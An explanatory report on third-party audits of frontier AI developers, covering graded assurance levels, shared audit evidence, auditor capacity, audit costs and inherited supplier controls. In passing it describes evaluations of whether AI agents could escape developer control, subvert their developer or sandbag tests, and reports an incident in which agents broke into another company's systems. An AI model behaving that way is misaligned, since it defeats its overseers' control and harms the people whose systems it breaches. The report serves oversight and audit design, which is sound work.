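# Graded and Shared Third-Party Audits of AI Developers, and the Risk That They Fail Together

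## What an audit of an AI developer is, and why its evidence might be graded and shared

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent body systematically checks the developer's safety and security claims or practices against stated criteria. The auditor examines non-public material, such as unreleased models, internal test results and access records, and reports a conclusion to people who will never see that material. Similarly, in financial auditing, an outside firm reads a company's private books and investors act on its opinion.

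*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for bringing auditing to "frontier" developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best available. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

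Suppose a developer releases a model and claims that the model's weights are protected and that the released model is the one its testers examined. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief with a copy can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. A customer cannot check either claim, because the weights sit on private servers and two versions of a model may answer most questions alike but differ on a few important ones.

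If an auditor accepts both claims, how much confidence that conclusion deserves depends on the work behind it. A few weeks of queries and a signed statement from the head of security give weaker support than months spent with the storage systems, the logs and the engineers. Brundage and colleagues propose stating this confidence as one of four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). They argue that a single standard of audit would be too thin where the stakes are highest and too burdensome where a lighter check would do.

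### Who takes part

The audited developer makes the claims and holds most of the evidence, which the auditor examines. The developer, a donor or, in principle, a government may commission and pay for the work. Customers, investors, insurers, regulators and other auditors are the relying parties, who act on the audit without having carried it out. Their needs differ. An insurer wants to price the chance that someone steals the model's weights, while a hospital that has bought access to the model cares more that it behaves like the one the testers saw.

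Who should pay for audits is the least settled of these matters. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards, and that Anthropic would pay for this directly. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic conceded that there is no established system for funding independent evaluation and said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

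Removing the fee solves only part of the problem, because the developer still decides who gets access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do on their own, takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments. METR's *Why donate?* credits its independence to a wide range of independent donors. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

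It may also influence what the relying parties get to read. Apollo Research, another evaluator, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms, which the relying parties had no part in negotiating. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions.

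### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences matter to anyone who has to act on the result. An evaluation is a test or analysis that measures properties of a model, system or organisation. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim or property is true. An audit judges whether a developer meets stated criteria, and may use many evaluations and verifications to do so.

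For the claim about the weights, an evaluation might involve hiring attackers to try to reach the stored weights and record how far they get. For the claim about the released model, a verification might compare a statistical signature of the model the testers examined with one taken from the public service, a method that Brundage and colleagues list. An auditor would use both results and also ask who can copy the weights, who approved the exceptions, and whether the attackers tried the backups or the research cluster where engineers keep older versions.

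Without such questions, an examiner can test one part of a company accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer may protect its public interface well but its internal storage badly. It may also keep the same model weights after testing but change the filters, standing instructions or tools around them, altering the product's behavior so that even a careful measurement of dangerous biological knowledge no longer describes what customers use.

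Some of the work outsiders do for developers is not auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and separates three functions. Confirmation checks whether the developer ran its own tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. Robustness work tests the same safety claims using the outsider's own methods. Supplementation gives the developer extra expertise or staff, and the Forum says this is less about evaluating claims. "External testers" listed in a release document may have done any of these, so a reader should find out which.

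Buck, a Redwood Research member who writes on the forum LessWrong, makes a different distinction, between generating facts and analysing evidence. The hired attackers generate a fact about the weight store, and a reviewer who checks that fact against the developer's logs and policies is analysing evidence. Buck thinks these tasks need different skills, sees little reason for one organisation to do both, and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating them. He also suspects that outsiders will generate only a small part of the relevant facts and that the company will report the rest. If he is right, even a good auditor's opinion on the weights will rest largely on the developer's own records, and the opinion's grade ought to reflect that.

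### Sharing a report and sharing an auditor

Shared evidence can mean either of two arrangements, with different benefits and different dangers.

Audit evidence can be shared by letting many parties read a single report on a developer. A bank, an insurer and a government department that all want to know whether the weights are safe can rely on the same examination. Brundage and colleagues expect this to help organisations with little AI expertise the most. Other auditors can use the report too, since Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

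Sharing a report saves repeated work, but readers have to trust the auditor because the report may give a conclusion without the private facts behind it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", a term he says he does not mean as an insult. Leaving out the facts protects trade secrets but prevents the bank from retracing the reasoning. If the auditor overlooked an unguarded copy of the weights, every reader of the report would be wrong at once, though all about the same developer.

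In the other arrangement, one auditor uses the same staff, tests or software on several developers. METR did this in a pilot assessment for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could escape their developers' control. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor who works with several companies can compare them, notice patterns and carry good safeguards from one to another.

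But an auditor that several developers share can miss the same problem at each of them. Suppose the auditor's signature software cannot distinguish a model from a lightly retrained copy. If three developers release altered models, the software will report a match each time, and all three sets of customers will be falsely reassured. These failures are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Most of the risk of correlated failure across developers comes from sharing an auditor or its tools. Sharing a report on one developer spreads any error in it to more readers but doesn't affect the audits of other developers. Reports on common suppliers are an exception. If several developers store their weights with the same cloud host and rely on the same report about that host, an error in the report affects all of them.

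A single audit can also cover several developers and be shared with many readers. METR's risk report covered four developers and anyone may read it, so a flaw in its method would affect the findings on all four and be passed on to every reader.

### Few evaluators, costly access and growing demand

The pressure to share audit evidence comes mainly from a shortage of auditors. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The sector has grown quickly since, from a small base. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. CNBC put METR's staff at fewer than 50 full-time employees. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform on industry tasks, grew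 from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

The METR figures compare pledges with receipts, which can differ a good deal. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative, more than all the contributions METR recorded for that year. The $71 million may likewise take years to arrive. No complete count of the sector seems to exist, and one would be hard to make because a consultancy of Accenture's size can move staff into the work whenever a client pays.

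METR's whole staff is tiny compared with the organisations it examines. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated from public profiles that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employ more than 11,000 people, 373 of them full-time on safety. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* published the estimate and reported that three of the companies consider it too low.

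Whether evaluators are shorter of money or of staff is debatable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described struggling to hire enough researchers despite the organisation's fundraising. These accounts can both be true if the best-known nonprofit finds it easier to raise money than to hire qualified staff, while smaller evaluators lack both. Deep access also quickly takes up staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic took six METR employees into its offices in October 2026, which by CNBC's count put more than 12 percent of METR's staff at one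 developer.

Access also requires money, computing power and security. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a realistic test of hacking ability would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's own tests takes substantial time and computing power, and needs a near-identical version of the model. Evaluators must also protect the secrets they hold. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security. For the developer in the example, each additional auditor with access to the weights is another place from which they could leak. This risk is a good reason to share one report among many readers,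 but it also counts against giving one small auditor the secrets of every developer.

Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and received four, NPR reported. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its evaluation to fit the time available. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such evaluations, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

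Demand for audits is rising. In late September 2026, the heads of six large US technology companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission audits.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist in December 2025. Parts of it now exist, but no published scheme for AI developers appears to combine graded audits, shared reports and credit for controls already checked at suppliers.

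| Practice | Standing among AI developers, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside tests of a model before release | In use, mostly voluntary, on terms that vary with each contract |
| Outside review of a developer's own risk report | In use in a few cases, among them METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk |
| Outside assessors working inside a developer | New in autumn 2026, with no agreed standards for access or reporting |
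| Stated assurance levels for audits of a whole company | Proposed in January 2026; early pilots at the lowest level only, and the proposers thought the upper two not yet feasible |
| Audit conclusions that lapse when their assumptions stop holding | Proposed |
| Credit for controls already checked at a cloud host or other supplier | Borrowed from other industries |

The inside assessments come closest to an audit, but how much they cover is disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026 and promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that nobody can read the company's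 internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR's own published proposal. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

The published scopes cover how models behave during training and internal use, and whether the developer's monitoring would catch misbehaviour. None mentions protecting model weights or checking that the model on sale is the one the testers examined.

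## Choosing how deep an audit must go

A customer or insurer who needs the two claims in the example settled has to decide how much work an auditor should do on them. Describing that choice as a "tier" of audit is ambiguous, because "tier" can refer to the depth of the evidence, the severity of the possible harm or the standing of the auditor.

### Three meanings of "tier"

Depth of evidence means how much the auditor saw and tested. Severity means how much damage a failure could do, whether or not anyone has looked for one. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by severity. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists among the Act's "high-risk" uses underwriting loans, deciding who is eligible for social benefits and determining medical care. Standing means who did the work and who vouches for them. In September 2026 California's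 governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

An audit can rank high on one of the three measures (the severity of the risk, the auditor's standing and the strength of the evidence) and low on another. Suppose a registered auditor spends two weeks querying a model that might help someone design a pathogen. The severity and the standing are high, but the evidence is limited. If a scheme merges all three into a single "top tier", a hospital may assume the audit was thorough. A little-known laboratory that spends six months inside a less dangerous company might get a lower grade despite having much better evidence. A regulator may care mainly whether the auditor is on the register, and an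 insurer may care mainly whether anyone tested the storage, but neither can tell from a merged grade.

California has so far treated two of these questions separately. The registry covers who the evaluators are, while a group of experts was due to advise in November 2026 on whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate audit. The White House pledge is less specific. The wording quoted by NPR calls only for an "auditor or evaluator", which could mean two weeks of tests or several years of inspection.

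The AI Assurance Levels mainly grade how deep an audit goes, but they also depend on who carries it out. Brundage and colleagues expect an accredited organisation to carry out an AAL-2 audit and think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement. An unaccredited laboratory could therefore do all the work of an AAL-2 audit and still not reach that level. A careful report would list the assurance level, the auditor's accreditation and the severity of the risk separately.

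### The four AI Assurance Levels

Some of the terms that define the levels come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, including its weights, and gray-box access falls between the two. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and sandbagging means a model performs worse on a test than it could. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its computing power, so that a large training run is hard to hide.

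| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box, to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements; organisation chart | Gray-box, to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; decision records; past incidents | White-box, to all models; detailed logs and compute accounts; authority to examine any area of concern | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance |
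| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; a few interviews | Repeating a sample of the developer's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for sandbagging; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Direct checks of every material part of the safety case and security protocols; extensive monitoring | Continuous verification that assumes the developer may cheat, using hardware and cryptographic records |
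| Can detect | Some unintentional errors; whether serious compliance work exists | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentation | Deliberate deception, as far as the verification equipment reaches |
| Cannot detect | Most fraud; problems outside the audited system | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves collusion between parties | New evasion techniques; tampered hardware supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptography |
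| Who audits | An outside evaluator, under lighter independence rules than at AAL-2 | Accredited evaluators under a lead auditor who takes responsibility | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body that reads unredacted reports | Accredited auditors and subcontractors, probably with a government |
| Readiness, January 2026 | Achievable now, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and protection of trade secrets | Very difficult at best | Infeasible |
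| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

What the reader must take on trust changes with each level. At AAL-1, the auditor relies on the developer's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor uses those statements to plan the work but bases conclusions on direct evidence. This still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving the team. An AAL-3 auditor mostly drops both assumptions, but still assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Each higher level also covers more of the company, which reduces the risk of judging the whole company sound because one part is.

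Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures and give a single figure for the two upper levels together. They think automation and reuse of equipment could lower costs, but that rising stakes may justify spending the savings on more computing power for the audits.

A buyer should write out the scheme's full name in a contract. Brundage and colleagues found that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and that security specialists use the same initials for Authenticator Assurance Levels, which grade how people prove their identity when they log in.

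### How close audits have come to AAL-2

As of November 2026, no auditor or developer appears to have published an audit rated AAL-2, although Brundage and colleagues had thought one would be possible by then. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that his institute planned pilots but did not intend to become the auditor itself. Two pieces of work at OpenAI are the nearest comparisons, though nobody seems to have given either an AAL rating.

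In the first, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, between July 21 and August 11, 2026. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. That access goes well beyond AAL-1, but the work covered a single system and lasted three weeks, while AAL-2 needs months. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so an outside reader could not have judged which level to assign the work.

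Apollo Research's assessment, which began under the agreements of November 2026, is longer and larger, at two person-years of work. thezvi lists the four claims that Apollo will test:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion
- the models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

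Apollo can consult training code, data, logs and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

The evidence on those four claims could reach the depth of AAL-2. It could not reach that depth for the company as a whole, because AAL-2 also covers governance records and interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, and OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo meets. The other assessors fill some of the gaps. Infobae reports that METR can decide what to investigate in one of its two assessments, and that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model. But each assessor has its own agreement and questions, whereas an AAL-2 audit has a lead auditor responsible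 for the overall conclusion.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have graded their conclusions for much longer. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's general standard for checking matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's compliance with a law. It recognises two levels, limited and reasonable assurance. At both levels, the auditor tries to reduce the risk of approving a statement that is materially wrong, meaning wrong in a way that matters to its users. The auditor accepts a higher risk when giving limited assurance.

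For limited assurance, the auditor identifies where errors are likely and looks there, often by questioning staff and checking whether trends make sense. The auditor may examine fewer items and may not test the controls at all. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must evaluate how the relevant controls are designed and confirm that they exist by some means other than asking the people responsible. An auditor who intends to rely on those controls must also test whether they work. In the running example, a limited assurance engagement might consist of interviewing the head of security, reading the access policy and comparing quarterly totals of log-ins to the weight store. A reasonable assurance engagement would also trace individual log entries to their approvals and try to log in with the accounts of people who have left.

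An auditor still has a duty to follow up in a limited engagement. For example, if the quarterly totals show an unexplained jump, the auditor must keep investigating until they can say either that the jump probably does not matter or that the developer's statement is wrong.

The two levels also differ in how the auditor words the conclusion. A reasonable-assurance conclusion takes a positive form, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied". A limited-assurance conclusion takes a negative form, in which the auditor reports having seen no reason to think that the entity broke the rules. Only the first gives an opinion that the statement is right, though the two may sound much alike to a casual reader. The standard therefore requires the auditor to state in a limited-assurance report that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. It also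 calls for a fuller account of the work than in a reasonable-assurance report, because the negative conclusion means little to a reader who doesn't know where the auditor looked.

Even with these rules, "limited" assurance covers a wide range. Under ISAE 3000, it runs from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. ISSA 5000, a newer standard for sustainability reports, keeps the same two levels, limited and reasonable. FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* describes it as the replacement for ISAE 3000 in that field. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute.

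AAL-1 is labelled "limited assurance" and AAL-3 "high assurance", but these labels are not equivalent to the accounting levels, which grade how sure the auditor is about a fixed subject. At higher AALs, the subject widens from one system to the whole company, and the audit should withstand more dishonesty. An auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance on one narrow point, such as whether two models match, in an engagement far too small for AAL-3.

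### What an auditor could sign at each level

The claim "the weights are protected" is too vague to audit at any level. Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are also unsuitable for a light one. Suppose the developer instead claims that only listed staff can copy the weights, every copy leaves a log entry, and a named manager approves exceptions. Suppose also that this claim is false because engineers keep an older set of weights on a research cluster where nobody logs access.

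After an AAL-1 audit, the strongest conclusion an auditor could honestly give might be: "We tested three versions of the model over four weeks and read the access policy. We saw nothing that contradicts the developer's statements about the weights or about which model it released. We did not verify either statement directly." The auditor has never looked at the cluster and would learn of the older copy only if someone mentioned it in an interview.

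At AAL-2 the auditor could write: "Over four months we tested access controls at the main weight store and at six other locations, and they worked as described. On the dates we checked, the public model's statistical signature matched that of the model the testers examined." This is substantive evidence on both claims, but the auditor would find the older copy only if the research cluster was one of the six locations, so a useful report would list them.

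An AAL-3 conclusion could cover the whole company over a period of time: "We monitored every location we could identify that holds weights, and every public release. We recorded no unapproved copies, and each release matched a version the testers had examined." An auditor with authority to look anywhere should find the cluster. The remaining risk is that someone has tampered with the monitoring.

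Nobody could honestly sign an AAL-4 conclusion today, because the methods don't exist. If they did, an auditor might conclude that hardware and cryptographic records would probably have exposed a substituted model even if the developer had worked to hide it. The claim about the weights would still be weaker. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the two upper levels with conclusions about training runs and limits on computing power, which compute accounting can check because large runs use so much of it. Copying a file uses almost none, so a system that reliably catches secret training could miss a stray set of weights.

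### A procedure for choosing a level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year have built a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not settle the matter further, but they name three considerations: the harm from an audit error, the developer's incentive to cut corners, and the cost. A commissioner could apply them in this order.

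1. Write the claim in a form an auditor can test, and name the decision that depends on it.
2. Estimate the loss if the audit wrongly supports the claim. Add up the losses of everyone who will rely on the report and of anyone else a failure would harm.
3. Ask what the developer would gain by deceiving the auditor, and whether it could. Where deception is a serious possibility, neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 is enough for that claim.
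4. Compare the extra cost of the next level with the loss it might prevent.
5. If the level required is out of reach, change the decision. An insurer can cap the payout, and a hospital can keep an older system ready to take over.

The fourth step needs some arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false, *L* the loss from relying on it, and *d* the amount by which the deeper audit lowers the chance of missing a serious defect when one is present. If people act on the defects an auditor finds, the deeper audit is worth buying when *p* × *L* × *d* is greater than its extra cost.

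If an AAL-1 audit costs $450,000, the middle of the estimated range, and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 adds $550,000. This example also assumes a 10 percent chance that the claim about the weights is false.

| Loss if the claim is false | Chance of falsehood × loss | Fall in the chance of a miss that would justify AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $500,000 | Impossible (over 100 percentage points) |
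| $50 million | $5 million | 11 points |
| $500 million | $50 million | About 1 point |

Nobody knows how often audits at each level miss problems, but the commissioner only has to judge whether the fall in the last column is believable. A fall of 11 points is easy to believe here, because the AAL-1 auditor never tested the weight store. But if the AAL-2 audit costs $2 million, the fall needed to justify it rises to 31 points for the same $50 million loss.

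Incentives affect the calculation through *d*. If the main worry is that the developer will deliberately hide the research cluster, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 may hardly reduce the chance of a miss, since both levels rely on the developer's good faith. A larger potential loss does not justify paying for the higher level when the extra work addresses a different problem.

The number of readers also matters. Ten banks might each stand to lose $5 million, too little for any of them to justify an AAL-2 audit alone. Together they stand to lose $50 million and would pay the fee only once. A report meant for sharing should usually go deeper than one written for a single reader. A developer that commissions the audit itself may count only its own losses and choose too low a level. Under ISAE 3000, by contrast, the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion for the report's users, the more assurance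 they need for it to be meaningful.

The level can vary by claim. ISAE 3000 lets an auditor give conclusions at different levels of assurance on different parts of a subject. A developer could buy an AAL-2 audit of the security of its model weights, because a theft cannot be undone, and a lighter audit of a claim that customers can partly check themselves.

### Objections to the levels

An AAL-2 audit should be more reliable than an AAL-1 audit, but the ranking doesn't show by how much. Nor do two AAL-1 audits add up to an AAL-2 audit if both rest on the same written statements. Accountants face the same limitation, since under ISAE 3000 the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified. Brundage and colleagues give no error rates and present the AALs as an initial vocabulary for making an audit's assumptions explicit. That is reasonable for a reader who studies the assumptions, but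 an insurer can't get an error rate from the AALs to use in a pricing model.

Even the ranking may not always hold, because deeper audits also attempt more. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result. Deep access also produces more material than a small team can read. After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, three outside researchers had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or short of key details. Access to every log doesn't provide a high level of assurance if auditors have no time to read them, so auditors should report how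 much of the evidence people examined themselves.

Companies may also advertise a low level as a pass. Fortune likens AAL-1 to the outside evaluations AI laboratories already undergo, so a developer might earn the label while changing little. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl compares the government-licensed verifiers in a related proposal to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to grade packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency withheld the top grade. Scholl expects a market in AI audits to reward speed and low cost in the same way.

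Brundage and colleagues anticipate part of this. They want reports to state the scope and level in a standard form, and standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. Someone would have to enforce both measures. They also point out that the level describes the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. But they expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before publication, so most published conclusions will probably be favourable, and readers may come to treat the level as a mark for safety. A commissioner can guard against this by copying the accountants' rule into the contract, so that whenever the developer quotes the level, it must also quote what an audit at that level cannot detect.

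Even a low minimum depth for audits would improve on some current practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

Brundage and colleagues accept the objection that the top two levels do not yet exist, and they call for research and pilots on both. Some of the technology is at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out secure enclaves, protected hardware in which an auditor can test a model while each side keeps its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in production. Current terms of access also fall well short of AAL-3, which lets an auditor examine any area of concern. OpenAI, for example, can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical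 difficulty. For now, a commissioner who suspects deception at the third step of the procedure cannot buy the audit that the procedure calls for. An insurer in that position might exclude losses from deliberate concealment, since an AAL-2 audit would probably not detect it.

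## Dividing controls between the developer and its suppliers

Companies other than the developer hold some of the evidence about the weights. The developer in the example rents storage from a cloud host, whose guards watch the doors and whose engineers replace the disks. The developer's auditor could ask to inspect the host's buildings, but a host with thousands of customers can hardly admit an auditor for each.

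Other industries handle this division through inheritance. An inherited control is one that an upstream provider operates and the developer gets credit for, based on the provider's own audit. An upstream provider is any supplier whose services or components the developer depends on. Inheritance avoids much repeated work, but it can also lead an auditor to credit a control that nobody has tested.

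### The steps of inheritance

1. List every control that the claim needs. For the weights, these include who can enter the server hall, who holds the encryption keys and who approves a copy.
2. Mark each control as the supplier's, shared, or the developer's own.
3. Obtain the supplier's audit report and check that it covers the services, sites and dates that matter to the developer.
4. Test the developer's own controls and its part of the shared ones.
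5. Record every control, or part of a control, that nobody has tested.

Shared controls cause the most trouble. HITRUST (2025), a US organisation that certifies information security, gives the example of a cloud service where the customer sets the minimum password length and the provider enforces it. If the customer never sets a sensible length, the provider's enforcement protects very little, even if it works perfectly. An auditor who has evidence for only one side of a shared control should therefore treat the whole control as lacking evidence, rather than give it partial credit.

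Marking the controls takes information from both companies. In slides on reusing security authorisations, NIST, the US standards institute, says the supplier should list the controls its customers may inherit, described in terms they can understand, and what the customers must still do themselves, such as configuring a feature or filling a gap. NIST says the customer should record which controls it inherits and which of those duties it has dealt with. An auditor can then compare the two documents line by line and follow up any duty missing from the customer's.

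The last step is the easiest to skip, because an untested control is often one that no auditor was assigned to test. The host's auditor tests only the host's services, and the developer's auditor may assume that the host's auditor tested more than that.

### What a supplier's report leaves out

A cloud host often offers customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the host's controls over matters such as security. The host may have suppliers of its own, such as a data-centre operator that rents it server halls or a storage firm that keeps its backups. Accountants call a supplier a subservice organisation only if the audited company needs the supplier's controls for its own to succeed, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*.

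The host can handle these suppliers in its report in two ways. Under the carve-out method, the examination excludes the supplier's services. The host must still describe what the supplier does and the types of controls it expects the supplier to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Under the inclusive method, the report also covers the supplier's people, processes and technology. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page from a compliance software company, calls this method uncommon.

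A carve-out report lists the controls that the host expects its supplier to have, and a hurried reader can mistake these for tested controls. For example, the host may write that it expects the data-centre operator to admit only authorised staff, but this does not show whether the operator does so. To find out, the developer has to get the operator's own report, confirm that someone tested those controls, and check for further carve-outs. An inclusive report makes these steps unnecessary, but the developer must still carry out its own part of the shared controls and provide evidence that it has.

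In a SOC 2 examination, the audited company's management chooses between the two methods. Management has no such choice in the broader examination that accountants offer of a whole organisation's cybersecurity. According to a comparison on the US Department of Labor's website (2022), management is responsible for every control in its cybersecurity programme, whoever performs it, and must describe them all. This approach is better for an audit at AAL-2 or above, which is supposed to support a conclusion about the company as a whole. A commissioner can require in the contract that the developer account for outsourced controls in the same list as its own.

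### How much a customer can inherit

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has long allowed agencies to inherit controls from the platforms they build on. Cloud.gov's *FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process* explains how this works for agencies that use its government hosting platform. The agency marks each control as inherited, shared or customer-owned. It refers to Cloud.gov's documents for inherited controls, documents its own portion of shared controls, and does all the implementation and provides all the evidence for customer-owned controls. An accredited assessor tests the shared and customer-owned controls. The agency doesn't retest the inherited ones each year because Cloud.gov monitors them.

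Of the 323 controls that apply, agencies inherit about 155 from Cloud.gov, share another 98 with it, and handle the remaining 70 or so themselves. Cloud.gov therefore takes full responsibility for 48 percent of the controls and contributes to 78 percent. Cloud.gov tells agencies in its summary that they can "inherit or share" roughly 60 percent, which matches neither figure. A developer should count from the supplier's control-by-control list instead of relying on the summary percentage.

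Cloud.gov's approval extends only to the Moderate level, so an agency with more sensitive data must add its own safeguards. AI audits will need a similar limit. If the host's auditor only interviewed managers and read policies, the developer's auditor can't present the host's controls as tested to AAL-2 depth, even if the rest of the audit was thorough.

A newer FedRAMP rule, *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), determines which suppliers belong on the list. It requires a cloud provider to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For each third-party resource in scope, the provider must document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, and what it does to limit the possible harm. The rule has applied since July 2026 to new certifications under FedRAMP's newer 20x route and will apply to the older Rev5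 route from January 2027. Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP has also listed these resources on each product's public Marketplace page.

An AI auditor could use the same wording and ask for every system likely to hold weights or to affect who can copy them. This request would cover the research cluster from the earlier example, where engineers kept an older set of weights, even though nobody at the developer thought of the cluster as storing weights.

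HITRUST goes further than FedRAMP by letting a customer import a supplier's scores. According to HITRUST's *External Inheritance*, the supplier must have completed and published a validated assessment and must approve each request. The customer can give an imported score full or partial weight, and can draw on several suppliers for the same requirement. HITRUST's 2025 guide states that a customer may inherit as many as 65–85 percent of requirements from cloud providers, though this figure is HITRUST's own. The guide also states that the customer stays fully accountable for its own risk.

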